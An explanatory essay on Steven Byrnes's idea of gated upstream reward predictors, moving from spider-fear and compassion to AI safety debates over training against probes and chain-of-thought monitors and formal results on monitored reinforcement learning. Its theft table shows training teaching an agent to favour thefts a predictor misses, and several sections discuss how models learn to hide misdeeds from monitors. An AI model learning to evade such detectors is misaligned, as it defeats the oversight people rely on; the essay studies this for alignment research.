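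When the animal looks at the drawing, the gate is open and "spider" is active, but the detector doesn't fire because it depends partly on movement. If the absence of a signal counts as zero here, the predictor correctly learns that drawings are harmless. But part of the correction goes to the shared weight, as it did in the value function, and if the drawing has only "spider" in common with a real spider, P(Y) ends up at −1/3. Learning about similar but harmless things can therefore weaken the fear of hidden spiders even if the gate closes at Y. How much the fear weakens depends on how the world model divides things into features. If the drawing also activates "in view" and has one further feature that marks it as a drawing, that feature can account for the whole difference between the drawing and a real spider. P(Y) then dips while the animal is learning about drawings and returns to −0.5.

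All this assumes the correct answer comes from the detector alone. If it comes from the animal's whole reaction, including the part the predictor triggered, then the fright at the drawing confirms the prediction that caused it and never fades. The mechanism can therefore preserve false alarms as well as useful aversions. Byrnes thinks some fears do work this way, and in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* he connects them with what the essayist Scott Alexander calls "trapped priors". If the very idea of spiders causes strong arousal, the brain gets no signal that a garden spider doesn't merit it, and the fear may survive thousands of harmless encounters.

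In the room with the hidden spider, the animal looks around carefully. It is attending to vision, so the gate is open. The detector is silent because the spider is behind the cupboard, and the concept is active because the animal hasn't forgotten about the spider. Under the attention rule, the predictor learns that a spider in this room is nothing to fear, and P(Y) falls by a fifth each time, as it did without the gate. Although the rule excludes cases where the animal isn't looking, it still includes cases where the animal is looking and the spider is out of sight, which is how Y was defined.

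Byrnes doesn't discuss this case, but his account of attention suggests a partial answer. He says that attending to vision forces the current thought to be consistent with what the eyes are taking in, and that attention can shift within a fraction of a second without our noticing. An animal searching the room might therefore alternate between looking at the wall, when "spider" is inactive, and thinking about the spider, when the gate is closed. The fear would survive to the extent that these moments stay separate. They probably won't stay completely separate, because he also says that a thought about something in view can include its presumed causes and expected consequences. If "spider" is active in one out of every hundred moments of looking, the average learning rate at Y is 0.001, and the predictor behaves like the one with the leaky gate.

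A stricter rule would let the predictor learn only when the detector fires. *Perils* describes something close to this, a learned detector for people that updates only when sensory input matches the innate signs of a person. Byrnes calls the description oversimplified, and it has to be, because a predictor that sees only positive examples never learns which cues to ignore. If the predictor has one more weight that is active in every situation, then after training on sightings alone, that weight carries a third of the penalty, and the animal permanently fears every situation at a level of −1/3.

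The table shows what each rule would do to the fear in four situations where the detector is silent.

| Situation | What should happen to the fear | Always learn | Learn while attending to vision | Learn only when the detector fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The animal looks at a drawing of a spider | Fade | Fades | Fades | Stays |
| It searches the cupboard and finds no spider | Fade | Fades | Fades | Stays |
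| It remembers the hidden spider with its eyes shut | Stay | Fades | Stays | Stays |
| It looks round the room where the spider is hiding | Stay | Fades | Fades, unless looking displaces the thought of the spider | Stays |

None of the three rules gets every row right. A gate would need information about whether looking would have revealed a spider if one were there to separate the empty cupboard from the room with the hidden spider. That information is in the world model, which represents cupboards and lines of sight. But a fixed circuit can't read the world model, for the same reason it couldn't detect the hidden spider. The gate would need its own learned predictor, with its own source of correct answers. This may be easier to engineer in a machine than to specify in a genome, because a machine can record which checks it ran and what each check could detect.

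### What the mechanism needs

An upstream predictor will keep an agent avoiding Y only if several conditions hold at once.

1. The agent must meet some detectable cases. Without any sightings, the predictor has nothing to generalise from.
2. The world model must represent Y, and must represent it with some of the same features as X. An animal that forgets a spider as soon as it is out of sight has no active concept for the predictor to respond to. If X and Y share no features, P(Y) is 0.
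3. The detector's signal must arrive while the right concept is active, or the predictor will learn to fear Taylor Swift.
4. A gate must let the predictor learn when the detector's silence is informative and stop it from learning otherwise.
5. The predictor's output must enter the reward. A predictor that recognised hidden spiders but affected nothing would leave V(Y) to fade as before.
6. The reward must not train the predictor or its inputs.

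The last condition is easy to overlook because in reinforcement learning the reward normally trains whatever it can reach. An agent with a P(Y) of −0.5 would get more reward if the "spider" weight were zero. It would also get more if its world model stopped representing hidden spiders, or represented them in a way the predictor couldn't detect. If training could make any of these changes, it would tend to do so.

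People who work on AI safety know this danger from proposals to inspect a network's internal activity for signs of deception and include the result in its reward. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's warning that training against a detector of bad thoughts partly favours bad thoughts that are harder to detect. Byrnes agrees, and thinks that straightforwardly training a language model this way is almost certainly a very bad idea.

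But Byrnes argues that the brain does something similar without the same result, because it stores beliefs and desires in different places and updates them differently. The predictor takes the beliefs as input, and its output affects the reward, which then changes the desires. The brain updates the beliefs using input from the senses, so no learning signal runs from the reward back to them.

A week after publishing the essay, he added a footnote admitting that this was too simple. Suppose an agent already has two deceptive plans, one that sets off the alarm and one that doesn't. The reward doesn't create the second plan, but if the agent tries that plan by chance, the reward will teach the agent to try it again. The separation is therefore only partial protection, and today's neural networks mostly lack it. One commenter suggests gradient routing, which confines chosen training updates to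 chosen parts of a network, so that such a reward would change only the parameters responsible for desires. The commenter adds that it isn't clear whether such parameters exist, or how to create them without making the network less capable.

### Compassion for people who are absent

Byrnes developed the mechanism to explain why people care about one another. He had argued in *Against empathy-by-default* that an aversion to other people's pain would fade if it came only from their pain resembling one's own, and the gate is his answer to that problem. He now refers readers to that essay for what goes wrong when the learning rate is never turned off.

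His example is Zoe, a tyrannical boss. Two predictors in your brain both estimate your level of physiological arousal. One takes its input from what you see and learns only while you are attending to what you see. Since meetings with Zoe tend to be stressful, it starts to raise your arousal when she approaches. The other takes its input from your sense of your body and learns only while you are attending to your body. It learns that feeling aroused goes with being aroused, which seems trivial.

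The second predictor becomes useful when you look at Zoe. Innate detectors for faces, voices and so on activate a signal that Byrnes labels "thinking of a conspecific" (a member of the same species). This signal withdraws your attention from your own body for a fraction of a second. During that time, the part of your world model that represents bodily feelings can settle into whatever fits your other thoughts, which are about Zoe. If she seems stressed, the second predictor responds to her stress, even if you are calm. The predictor doesn't learn while you aren't attending to your body, so your calm doesn't correct it.

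This gate is better designed than the one for spiders because the signal that turns the predictor towards Zoe's feelings also turns off its learning, whereas nothing in the brainstem marks a spider as hidden. Byrnes hypothesizes that the brainstem then combines the signal with a similar prediction of pleasure or displeasure to estimate how the other person feels. Their displeasure produces a negative reward if you regard them as a friend and a positive one if you regard them as an enemy. The size of the reward depends on how important the encounter seems to you. Byrnes describes specific circuits like this one as much more speculative than the rest of the theory.

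People also care about friends who are far away, even with no face or voice to activate the innate detectors. Byrnes explains this with additional short-term predictors, which learn to anticipate the social signals and can then trigger them from a thought alone. This raises the hidden spider problem again. Someone who thinks of an absent friend while looking at a wall is attending to vision, and their innate detectors register nobody. If the predictor learned from this that no person was involved, people would gradually stop responding to anyone who wasn't in the room. For Byrnes's account to work, the gate has to be closed at such moments.

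*Perils* uses this account to explain why people would refuse to vaporise a planet of distant aliens for a bubble tea. In the full thought experiment, "Omega hates aliens", an all-powerful being called Omega makes Byrnes offers over several days. On the first day, Omega offers to save 100,000 people from contracting HIV if Byrnes lets him put a speck of dust in one alien's eye. Byrnes says he would accept. The offers then get steadily worse, and by the tenth day Byrnes refuses. He built the sequence to match an AI system that begins with small breaches of the rules, is rewarded for them, and goes on to larger ones.

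If each press counts as a visit to Y, a purely downstream learner that had accepted nine offers would have about 13% of its original aversion left on the tenth day. Byrnes expects his own aversion to be intact, because the predictor that makes the thought of the aliens' suffering unpleasant learned about people when they were present and doesn't update when they are absent. It keeps responding to his thoughts, so he doesn't learn from the aliens' silence that hurting them is harmless.

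The thought experiment shows how the theory would account for the refusal, but it gives the theory little support. The ten days of bargaining with Omega are hypothetical, and a single refusal on the last day could come from a principle as easily as from a reward signal. A commenter offers a rival explanation in which culture plays a much larger part. On this view, people have extended their sympathies by reasoning about them, and exposure has turned ideas such as utilitarianism, which hardly anyone held before the eighteenth century, into gut feelings for some people. The commenter points out that for most of history almost nobody objected to slavery, though many lived with slaves and saw them suffer every day.

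Slavery is an awkward case for the theory because slaves had faces and voices, which would have triggered any innate detector for people. Byrnes's circuit can accommodate it, since an owner who saw slaves as enemies or as unimportant would feel little or no sympathy. But because the theory can account for both concern for unseen aliens and indifference to people in the same room, neither gives it much support. It needs evidence about when people's sympathy fades.

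### Stopping all value learning early

A simpler way to keep V(Y) at −0.5 would be to stop updating the value function after a certain time, while the agent keeps learning about the world. *Perils* rejects this remedy, called early stopping, as too crude.

Early stopping is a standard defence against overfitting in machine learning. The first updates usually capture the real pattern in the data and later ones fit the noise, so it helps to stop in between. Byrnes doubts that desires follow this order. He expects an agent to learn "don't get caught being misleading" before "don't be misleading", because getting caught is directly linked to the other person's immediate annoyance. If so, the agent has the wrong desire from the first update, and there is no good moment to stop.

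Choosing when to stop the learning is difficult even in the three-weight learner, where resemblance initially favors avoidance. V(Y) falls to −0.5 only if the agent meets many visible spiders before it meets any hidden ones. If the two alternate from the start, V(Y) gets no lower than about −0.22, which it reaches after the fifth visible spider, and then the aversion fades. If an engineer stopped the learning at that low point, V(X) would be only −0.63, and the agent would still not be afraid enough of spiders it could see.

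Stopping learning early also makes the agent's desires harder to predict. They then depend on what the agent happened to experience first, and perhaps on the random numbers used to initialise it, whereas if learning continues indefinitely, one can at least study the reward function to see what would score well. Byrnes considers this a minor problem. The harm to the agent's abilities also seems manageable to him. Some competence may depend on learned habits, which are themselves a kind of desire, but engineers could let these keep developing if they kept them too weak to override the important desires.

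Byrnes worries more about what happens to frozen desires as the agent learns, because each desire is attached to a concept and learning changes concepts. Suppose an agent wants "human flourishing" and considers persuading an unhappy religious fundamentalist to give up their faith. The plan fits some connotations of the phrase and conflicts with others. A person in doubt would think about the case from several angles and notice how each one felt, consulting their innate social reactions again. Byrnes warns that this makes the concept look more reliable than it is. For us, "flourishing" is close to a synonym for "good", so we use our whole moral sense when we apply it to a strange new case. An agent with only the frozen concept might form a preference more or less at random, or feel nothing.

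The commenter who raised slavery isn't convinced that an AI system would be so helpless. They think models like Claude Opus already reason in detail about somewhat unfamiliar cases, using moral intuitions from some mixture of human writing and later training.

Byrnes's alternative is to block some changes to desires and allow others. In 2023 he proposed a version that would find a concept such as "human flourishing" inside a trained system, manually make it a very strong desire, and prevent any other desire from becoming comparably strong. He has since become more pessimistic about this version because it has the same problem with shifting concepts. Gated updating is more selective because it freezes the predictor only while people are absent. When they return, the predictor learns again, so the innate reactions that trained it can keep correcting it.

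## How an upstream predictor can fail

With an upstream predictor, an animal no longer feels much better when it shuts its eyes to a spider, but it can still feel better by thinking about something else. The predictor responds to the concept "spider" in the world model, so the penalty stops when that concept is no longer active, even if the spider is still there.

### Looking away

Byrnes treats this problem most fully for sympathy. In *Social drives 1* he uses "Sympathy Reward" for the pleasure or displeasure people get when a friend, or someone they admire, seems to be happy or miserable. This reward motivates people to help each other, but it also motivates them to ignore suffering, because they avoid the displeasure if the sympathy never starts.

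Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent gets a reward of −0.5 when it believes a friend is suffering. Helping ends the suffering and brings −0.2 instead, while thinking about something else brings 0. An agent that learns from these rewards alone will ignore the friend. Making the predictor ten times as strong doesn't change this, because helping and ignoring both avoid the penalty.

The simplest way to ignore someone is to look away. Byrnes lists four others, which mostly correspond to parts of the circuit he proposes for compassion. A person can attend to the sufferer without triggering the innate signal for thinking about another person, perhaps by concentrating on a deformity instead of the face, or by seeing the sufferer as an automaton without real desires. They can also come to see the sufferer as an enemy, which turns the penalty into a pleasure, or as unimportant, which shrinks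 it. Or they can find reasons to believe the sufferer is doing fine. Byrnes thinks people do all of these, helped by motivated reasoning. In the comments he adds that because attention is partly voluntary, people partly choose whether someone feels like a friend or an enemy, and they tend to choose what feels better overall.

Some of these strategies leave the agent's knowledge intact. A person who thinks of a prisoner as an enemy may know exactly how much the prisoner is suffering. In a discussion under *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, a commenter suggested that the brain's reading of other people's feelings is hard to corrupt because an accurate reading is useful for so much else. Byrnes replied that this usefulness protects the reading but not its connection to the reward, so the beliefs can go on working well while their link to desires is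 weak or absent.

His main example is a conjecture about autism, which he implies some readers will find controversial. He thinks many autistic people find innate social reactions, such as the arousal from eye contact, so strong that from early childhood they unconsciously learn to avoid triggering them. As adults they may understand that someone is angry with them without having the immediate reaction that other people have. If he is right, a learner can disconnect a built-in reward from a belief while the belief stays accurate.

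Byrnes finds it easy to explain why people sometimes look away from a suffering friend, but he is puzzled that anyone ever pays attention. Part of his answer is another reward from the same circuit, "Approval Reward", which makes it pleasant to be liked and admired. People enjoy imagining themselves as obviously compassionate, because others would think well of them. If this pleasure adds 0.3 to the reward for helping, the total rises from −0.2 to 0.1, which is better than ignoring the friend. He also points to anxiety, which can force an unpleasant thought back into attention. If the friend's suffering comes to mind half the time anyway, ignoring it has an average reward of −0.25, slightly worse than the −0.2 for helping. In that case, a stronger predictor does make helping more likely. Love and a general drive to think about other people and spend time with them may also make paying attention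 rewarding.

Involuntary attention seems the most dependable of these counterweights. Approval Reward also responds to thoughts, so a person can enjoy feeling compassionate without helping anyone. A machine given only the predictor would have the incentive to look away from harm but none of the counterweights.

Even an agent that keeps paying attention may act on the wrong thing. Sympathy depends on how someone seems to feel, so changing the feeling removes the penalty as effectively as changing the person's circumstances. Byrnes says that sympathy gives people some motivation to slip a magical antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink against the friend's wishes, and he lists past lobotomies alongside this example. He thinks Approval Reward usually outweighs this motivation. Because sympathy depends on appearances, a good actor can also manipulate sympathetic people by faking distress.

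### Misses and false alarms

A predictor can also be wrong when the agent has no wish to deceive itself. Byrnes writes that, in one sense, people "should" feel sympathy for exactly the beings whose interests matter morally, though he leaves open which beings those are. By that standard, the predictor misses a harm when people are indifferent to the suffering of slaves and raises a false alarm when they feel strong concern for teddy bears. His real-life example of a false alarm is Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who tried to help the chatbot LaMDA. Byrnes takes no position on insects, but if they feel nothing, campaigners for insect welfare are wasting their time.

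People have more reason to cultivate misses than false alarms, because a miss spares them displeasure. In principle, they could also gain by attributing minds to things that seem happy and sharing their joy, but Byrnes struggles to think of examples. He has better examples of false alarms in which the imagined creature is suffering. Someone worried that insects suffer on a massive scale may be unable to stop thinking about it, and may construct a story that justifies the worry, whether or not the story is true.

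A gate that stops the predictor from learning when the ground truth gives no signal preserves the predictor's errors, whether its penalties are too large or too small. Suppose the predictor has learned from visible cases with ten features and gives each feature a weight of −0.1. An undetectable case that shares nine of them gets a penalty of −0.9, and one that shares a single feature gets −0.1. These penalties measure resemblance to the visible cases, so they would be the same if the first case were harmless and the second a catastrophe, and the closed gate keeps them from changing.

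Opening the gate would reduce the false alarm but make the miss worse. If the predictor treated silence as a correct answer of 0 and each visit moved its estimate a fifth of the way there, ten visits would reduce the false alarm from −0.9 to about −0.1, but they would also reduce the response to the catastrophe from −0.1 to about −0.01. To correct the miss, the predictor needs a case that contains the missing features and that the reward function can detect. For example, someone who has only read about a famine might meet a person who lived through it.

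A commenter on *Social drives 1* describes a pattern that may be an example. Compassion doesn't grow with the number of victims, and it often gives way to numbness unless one victim becomes vivid, whereas stage fright does seem to grow with the size of the audience. Byrnes replies that a news report about a distant earthquake is several steps removed from the innate signals that trained the predictor. A performer can meet the eyes of one real person after another, so those signals act at full strength. If he is right, the size of a disaster is one of the features the predictor never learned to give much weight.

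The gate can't fully explain slave owners' indifference to their slaves, since the owners saw them every day. If the owners thought of them as enemies or as unimportant, the predictor would have learned from a weakened reaction even face to face, and the gate would then preserve what the predictor had learned. Teddy bears may produce the opposite error in the same way. If an innate face detector responds to button eyes, as the spider detector responds to centipedes, then looking at the bear for longer won't correct the predictor.

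The commenter who brought up numbness and stage fright complains that Byrnes seems to add parts to his model as he goes along, and proposes several experiments. Byrnes admits the risk of "post-hoc storytelling" and says that some of his replies were early brainstorming and that he had little confidence in them. But he doubts that psychological experiments of this kind are worth the time, because he could easily explain either result. That worry is reasonable, but it also means that the list of failures is little help in predicting which one to expect in a new case.

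### Training against a reading of the mind

An agent that looks away changes what it thinks about. In machine learning, there is also a danger that training will change how a network represents its thoughts, so that the predictor no longer detects them. The debate about this danger concerns interpretability, the study of what a neural network's internal activity represents. A common tool is the probe, a small model trained to read one thing from that activity, such as whether the network is being deceptive. Byrnes's argument covers any system that takes in the activity and returns a number, which he says could even be a team of researchers who pause the model after every step and study it for a week. If the number enters the reward, the system acts as an upstream predictor.

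Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of advanced AI, warned in 2022 that such training favours bad thoughts that are harder to detect. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, turned this objection into a rule in 2025, arguing that developers should train a model only on its final output, never on the method that produced it or on a tool that reads the method. He called training on the method or the tool "the most forbidden technique". Developers need the tool to find out that the model is misbehaving, and training on it teaches the model to defeat it. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, a guide to interpretability for general readers, makes a similar point about AI systems that translate a model's internal activity into English. These systems can show that a model is bad but won't make it less bad, and pushing the model too hard to avoid setting them off teaches it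 to hide its misdeeds.

The objection is that the training produces concealment instead of good motives, and that it also ruins a tool the developers needed for checking. For ordinary language models, Byrnes would set the objection aside only if interpretability became so thorough that no bad thought could go undetected, which he calls a long shot. In his February 2026 reply, he discusses a different design and mainly addresses the claim about concealment.

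The reply rests on the separation of beliefs from desires. In its simplest form, let **b** be the activity of the world model, which represents the agent's beliefs. The predictor and the value function each put their own weights on it:

P = **w** · **b**

V = **v** · **b**

Prediction errors train the world model, which produces **b**. The ground truth trains **w** when the gate is open. The reward, which includes P, trains only **v**, so a strongly negative P lowers the value of a deceptive plan without changing the representation of deception that **w** receives. If the whole network is trained against the predictor's output, the correction can also change the weights that produce **b**. A small change to those weights may suppress the output more easily than a change of plan would.

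Byrnes acknowledges in a later correction that the reward still reinforces a plan that the predictor happens to miss. How much this matters depends on what else the agent could do. Suppose an agent can gain 0.2 by stealing, and the predictor adds a penalty of −1 whenever it recognises the theft. Abstaining earns 0, a recognised theft earns −0.8 and an unrecognised theft earns 0.2. At first the agent abstains half the time, and 1% of all its attempts are thefts that the predictor misses. Suppose also that each round of training multiplies every plan's share by e raised to the power of its reward, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%.

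| Round | Abstains | Theft the predictor recognises | Theft the predictor misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 49% | 1% |
| 5 | 93% | 2% | 5% |
| 20 | 48% | 0% | 52% |
| 40 | 2% | 0% | 98% |

After five rounds the training looks like a success, since theft has fallen from half of all attempts to about 7%. By round 20 the agent steals more than half the time and the predictor gives no warning, even though the agent's beliefs and the predictor's weights have not changed.

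If the missed theft had started at 0%, it would have stayed there, because multiplication can't create a plan the agent never tries. Byrnes relies on this when he says the design is still much less obviously doomed than the usual one. But he also thinks an agent may get around this by stumbling on a plan that only partly escapes the predictor, receiving some reward for it, and improving it step by step.

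The outcome also changes if abstaining leaves time for an honest job. If the job earns 0.2, the recognised thefts disappear, but the missed ones, which have no advantage over honest work, end at about 2% of attempts. If the job earns more than 0.2, the missed thefts dwindle towards zero. Whether the training produces concealment or honesty therefore depends partly on how much honest work earns.

Byrnes doesn't claim that the separation solves the problem. He writes that human social instincts that look robustly kind in theory are less so in practice, for reasons such as the motivated inattention described above. He allows that the approach may not be viable at all, and asks only that people study it.

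### Whether to use internal readings at all

In February 2026 the same question was at the centre of a public argument about Goodfire, an interpretability start-up. Goodfire had set out a programme it calls "intentional design", in which researchers would find out what a model is about to learn from a piece of data and intervene to change what it learns. Critics accused the company of preparing to break the rule. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, answered them in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026).

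Nanda's best argument is that all training relies on imperfect proxies for what developers want. For example, a model can learn to score well with a judge without being good. He sees no fundamental reason to accept optimising against behaviour but reject optimising against internals, and he thinks only experiments can show which does more damage. Some things may also be much easier to specify using a model's internals, such as whether it did the right thing for the right reason or only because it knew someone was watching. An undetected lie is another example, because a reward based on visible behaviour cannot penalise it.

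A commenter under Nanda's post notes that developers have long used something close to the forbidden technique. The reward models that supply the signal in much language-model training are close to probes, because they apply a set of weights to the activity in a network's final layer. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a conventional reward model reads its own activity as it processes an answer, whereas a deception probe reads the activity of the model being trained, which is what Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz worry about.

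Bronson Schoen makes the strongest reply. His main concern is keeping a "held out detector", one that played no part in training. Developers who train on behaviour can still inspect the written reasoning that led to it and the internal activity behind that reasoning. If they train on the internal activity and then see nothing bad in it, the model may be good, or it may have bad thoughts that no longer show, and they have lost the detector they could have used to tell which. He also expects AI companies to assume that a useful method is harmless until someone proves otherwise, which he calls an inverted burden of proof.

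*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (April 2026) retells an example from Matt MacDermott that quantifies the value of keeping a detector out of training. ("CoT" is chain of thought, the reasoning a language model writes before it answers.) Suppose only 10% of the models a developer trains are aligned, meaning their goals match what the developer intends. A test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of the rest. Out of a hundred models, nine aligned and nine misaligned ones pass, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the developer instead trains models to pass the test, and they can easily learn to pass without becoming aligned, then all hundred pass and only ten are aligned.

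This result depends mostly on the assumption that passing is easy. Training on the test would do better than only testing if it reformed more than forty of the ninety misaligned models. Only testing also means training between five and six models for each one the developer keeps, since only eighteen in a hundred pass. But a developer who only tests knows roughly how likely a passing model is to be aligned, while one who trains on the test can't tell from the passes how many models it reformed.

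Nanda's answer to Schoen is that interpretability has more than one tool. If training spoils one kind of probe, another kind may still work, and a probe for a different concept may be unaffected. He also doubts that the tools are good enough yet for their loss to matter much, since he knows of no lie detector for language models that he would trust. He would want evidence that the training fails at its purpose or breaks a tool that people need. This is a fair description of the tools he had in February 2026, but Schoen's worry remains, because a developer needs to know in advance that the reserve detector won't fail along with the one used in training, and two detectors that read the same network may have the same blind spots.

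The industry tries to keep at least one reading out of the training signal. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends that developers avoid training the chain of thought to "look nice", other things being equal. This recommendation is hard to follow. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, technical errors exposed the reasoning of several Claude models to the training signal. Following the recommendation also doesn't guarantee readable reasoning. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that training on outputs alone can also make the reasoning less readable.

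Another disagreement concerns whether developers should keep retraining a probe while they use it to train a model. Nanda thinks this would probably make the method more effective, but it worries him more than using a frozen probe. If the probe stays frozen, developers can probably train a new one afterwards and see how the model has changed. If they keep retraining it, they repeatedly push the model towards activity that no probe of that kind can read. A commenter objects that if the model has shifted its representations in a way that retraining the probe can correct, it may keep doing so, and each round would then be no riskier than the last. Nanda replies that the pressure accumulates, and he expects it to break the probe eventually.

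Byrnes's predictor resembles the version that worries Nanda, since it learns again every time a spider or a friend comes into view. In a brain, the separation of beliefs from desires would make this safe, because the accumulated pressure from repeated retraining acts on desires and not on the world model. In a language model, where the same weights may serve both beliefs and desires, retraining keeps the predictor up to date but causes the problem Nanda describes.

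Freezing the predictor causes a different problem when the agent keeps learning. Byrnes raises it in an exchange about *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, whose author had proposed repeating a model's moral training at intervals while it learns new skills. Byrnes argues that if the model judges its own conduct, its judgement will drift as the rest of the model changes. If a fixed judge does it, strong training will exploit the judge's weaknesses, and weak training will eventually fail to correct the drift. The author hopes that several strong judges with different weaknesses could keep the drift within bounds, and suggests that when one of them detects misbehaviour, developers should teach the model the principle it violated instead of only penalising the act. The author expects the repeated training and the drift to settle into a stable cycle, but presents the essay's conclusions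 as a best guess.

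## Formal results on harms missing from the feedback

Byrnes's gate on the predictor depends on distinguishing a missing reward from a reward of zero. Several groups of computer scientists have proved what a learner can work out when part of its feedback is missing. Their theorems show what any mechanism like Byrnes's would need, although they are not about his mechanism specifically.

For example, a robot might spend each hour either in a kitchen with a camera or in a hall without one. All rewards lie between −1 and 1. An hour in the kitchen has a reward of −0.1, which the robot observes. An hour in the hall has a true reward of −1, because the robot's wheels scratch the floor, but the robot observes no reward there. If the program records the missing reward as 0, the hall looks better than the kitchen, so the robot moves there for good and does ten times as much harm as it would in the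 kitchen.

If the program treats the reward as missing, it makes no update, and V(hall) keeps its starting value. A robot that starts with V(hall) at 0 still moves to the hall, and one that starts with it at −1 stays in the kitchen. Skipping the update therefore preserves an aversion the robot already has, but the robot can't learn from its experience whether to avoid the hall, because a hall worth +1 would produce exactly the same record.

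### When nothing marks the reward as missing

The robot is worse off if it can't tell that the hall has no camera and reads a reward of 0 there. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues studied this situation in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017). In their model, every state has a true reward and an observed one, and a corruption function turns the true reward into the observed one. An undetected harm is then a state where the function turns a true reward of −1 into an observed reward of 0.

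A policy's regret is the amount of true reward it loses compared with the best policy. If any true rewards and any corruption are possible, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. This is because any set of observations is consistent with some true rewards and with their exact reverse, and a policy that does well in one case does badly in the other. The assumption that any corruption is possible is very pessimistic, since it allows for sensors that report every disaster as a success, but the result shows that no learner can overcome faulty rewards by cleverness alone.

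Ordinarily a learner gets feedback only about the state it is in. Their positive result assumes that it can also get reports about a state from other states, as when someone in the kitchen tells the robot that the hall floor is scratched. If at most *q* states give false reports, and the learner gets reports about each state from at least 2*q* + 1 different states, the majority is always right and the learner can recover the true rewards. With one unreliable state, three reports about each state are enough. The learner must know the limit *q* in advance and cannot work it out from the rewards.

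### When the learner knows that a reward is missing

*Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) studies a learner with more information. The example is a household robot that gets feedback from its owner and from sensors around the home. If it spills water while the owner is out, it receives no penalty, but the spill is just as bad. The paper models this with a "monitor", a process separate from the environment that determines which rewards the robot sees. When a reward is hidden, the robot receives a special symbol instead of a number. Its task is to maximise the true rewards, seen or unseen, minus any penalties for being monitored.

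They compare several learners on a small grid where reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, stepping on a penalty square gives −10, and asking to see a reward gives −0.2. A learner that treats a missing reward as 0 crosses the penalty squares without asking to see the rewards, then asks just before it reaches the goal. A learner that updates only when it sees a reward ends up asking at every step, because it has learned nothing about acting without asking. The learner that succeeds keeps a running average of the rewards it has seen for each square and action, and uses that average whenever a reward is missing.

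Parisi and colleagues prove that this last method converges to the best policy if there are finitely many states and actions, the learner can keep returning to every combination of environment and monitor state, and every action in every environment state has some chance of having its reward shown. The proof also assumes that the monitor is truthful, meaning that it shows either the true reward or nothing.

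The running average is a simple upstream predictor with a gate. It learns only when a reward is visible, its output replaces the reward at other times, and the value function learns from that output. The robot's aversion to a penalty square doesn't fade, however often it crosses the square unwatched. This result comes closest to proving that gated updating works.

But the proof doesn't address the hard parts of Byrnes's problem. The learner is given a special symbol that marks when to close the gate, whereas an animal has to work that out for itself. The table of averages also has only one entry for each square and action, whether or not anyone is watching, so the designer has decided in advance that being watched doesn't change how bad an act is. The table therefore can't represent the distinction an agent draws when it learns "don't steal unless you can get away with it." Finally, the theorem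 requires the reward for Y to be visible sometimes. That may be true of a theft, which a supervisor could happen to see, but it isn't true of a harm that no sensor ever registers.

Even when rewards are sometimes visible, the learner has to act to see them. Learners are usually made to explore through optimism, which means they assume that any untried action is excellent, try it and correct the estimate. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) shows how this can fail, using a grid with a small coin nearby and a large one further away. Every step carries a penalty, and the agent can see the coins' rewards only after it presses a button. Since it expects both coins to be excellent, it takes the nearer one to end the penalties sooner. It doesn't see what the coin was worth, so it does the same next time. To correct its estimate, it would first have to press the button, but by its current estimates that would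 add penalties for no gain.

### Assuming the worst

If some rewards are never visible, the learner may have no way of finding the best policy. In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) propose that it aim instead for the minimax-optimal policy. Of all the worlds that would look the same to the learner, they take the one in which every permanently hidden reward has the lowest possible value, and the minimax-optimal policy is the best policy for that world.

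In the paper's illustration, an agent can go right to a snake, up to some gold bars, or left to either another snake or a treasure chest worth more than the gold. The agent never sees what is on the left. It assumes a snake and takes the gold, even if the chest is there.

A learner that was pessimistic from the start would never discover the rewards it could have seen. The proposed algorithm therefore divides its time between looking for rewards it has never observed and acting on what it knows, with the worst assumed about the rest. Kazemipour and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, its policy is within ε of the minimax-optimal value at all but a limited number of steps. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, that number is

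|S| · |A| · H / (ε³ · (1 − γ)⁵ · ρ)

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, H is the length of the longest episode and γ is the discount. The new quantity is ρ, the smallest chance of seeing any reward that can be seen at all. If that chance drops from certainty to 5%, the bound grows twentyfold. They also show, in a simpler setting, that no algorithm could essentially improve on this dependence.

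Pessimism of this kind makes an agent keep avoiding a hidden harm even if it resembles no known harm, because the agent never treats missing feedback as evidence of safety. But the agent also treats a room with a hidden spider and a room with a hidden bowl of fruit as equally bad if it can never see the reward in either. In the example with the kitchen and the hall, the robot gains 0.9 an hour from pessimism if the hall is worth −1 and loses 1.1 an hour if the hall is worth +1. To avoid one hidden thing and approach another, an agent has to use what it knows about them, which again means relying on resemblance.

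### Filling the gap by resemblance

Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, do this by replacing the table of averages with a neural network that predicts rewards. Their results are experimental and test an assumption that the theorems leave open. A simulated robot waters plants in a room. It earns 1 for watering a dry plant and loses 1 for watering a wet one and 0.2 for spilling water on the floor. The network trains only on rewards from the left half of the room, where monitoring is on, and the robot learns to act from the network's predictions in both halves.

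The robot watered plants about equally well on both sides. In the formal theory this task has no solution, because the robot's experience fits both a world where the plants on the right need water and one where they don't. The network got the answer right because it treated similar plants alike.

Then Mohammedalamen and Bowling added cacti to the right half only and set a penalty of 1 for watering one. The cacti had a different code in the robot's input, but the robot watered them about as often as the plants. The network never received the penalty, so nothing corrected the mistake. The robot succeeded with the plants and failed with the cacti because of the same tendency to generalise, and it had no way to tell the two cases apart.

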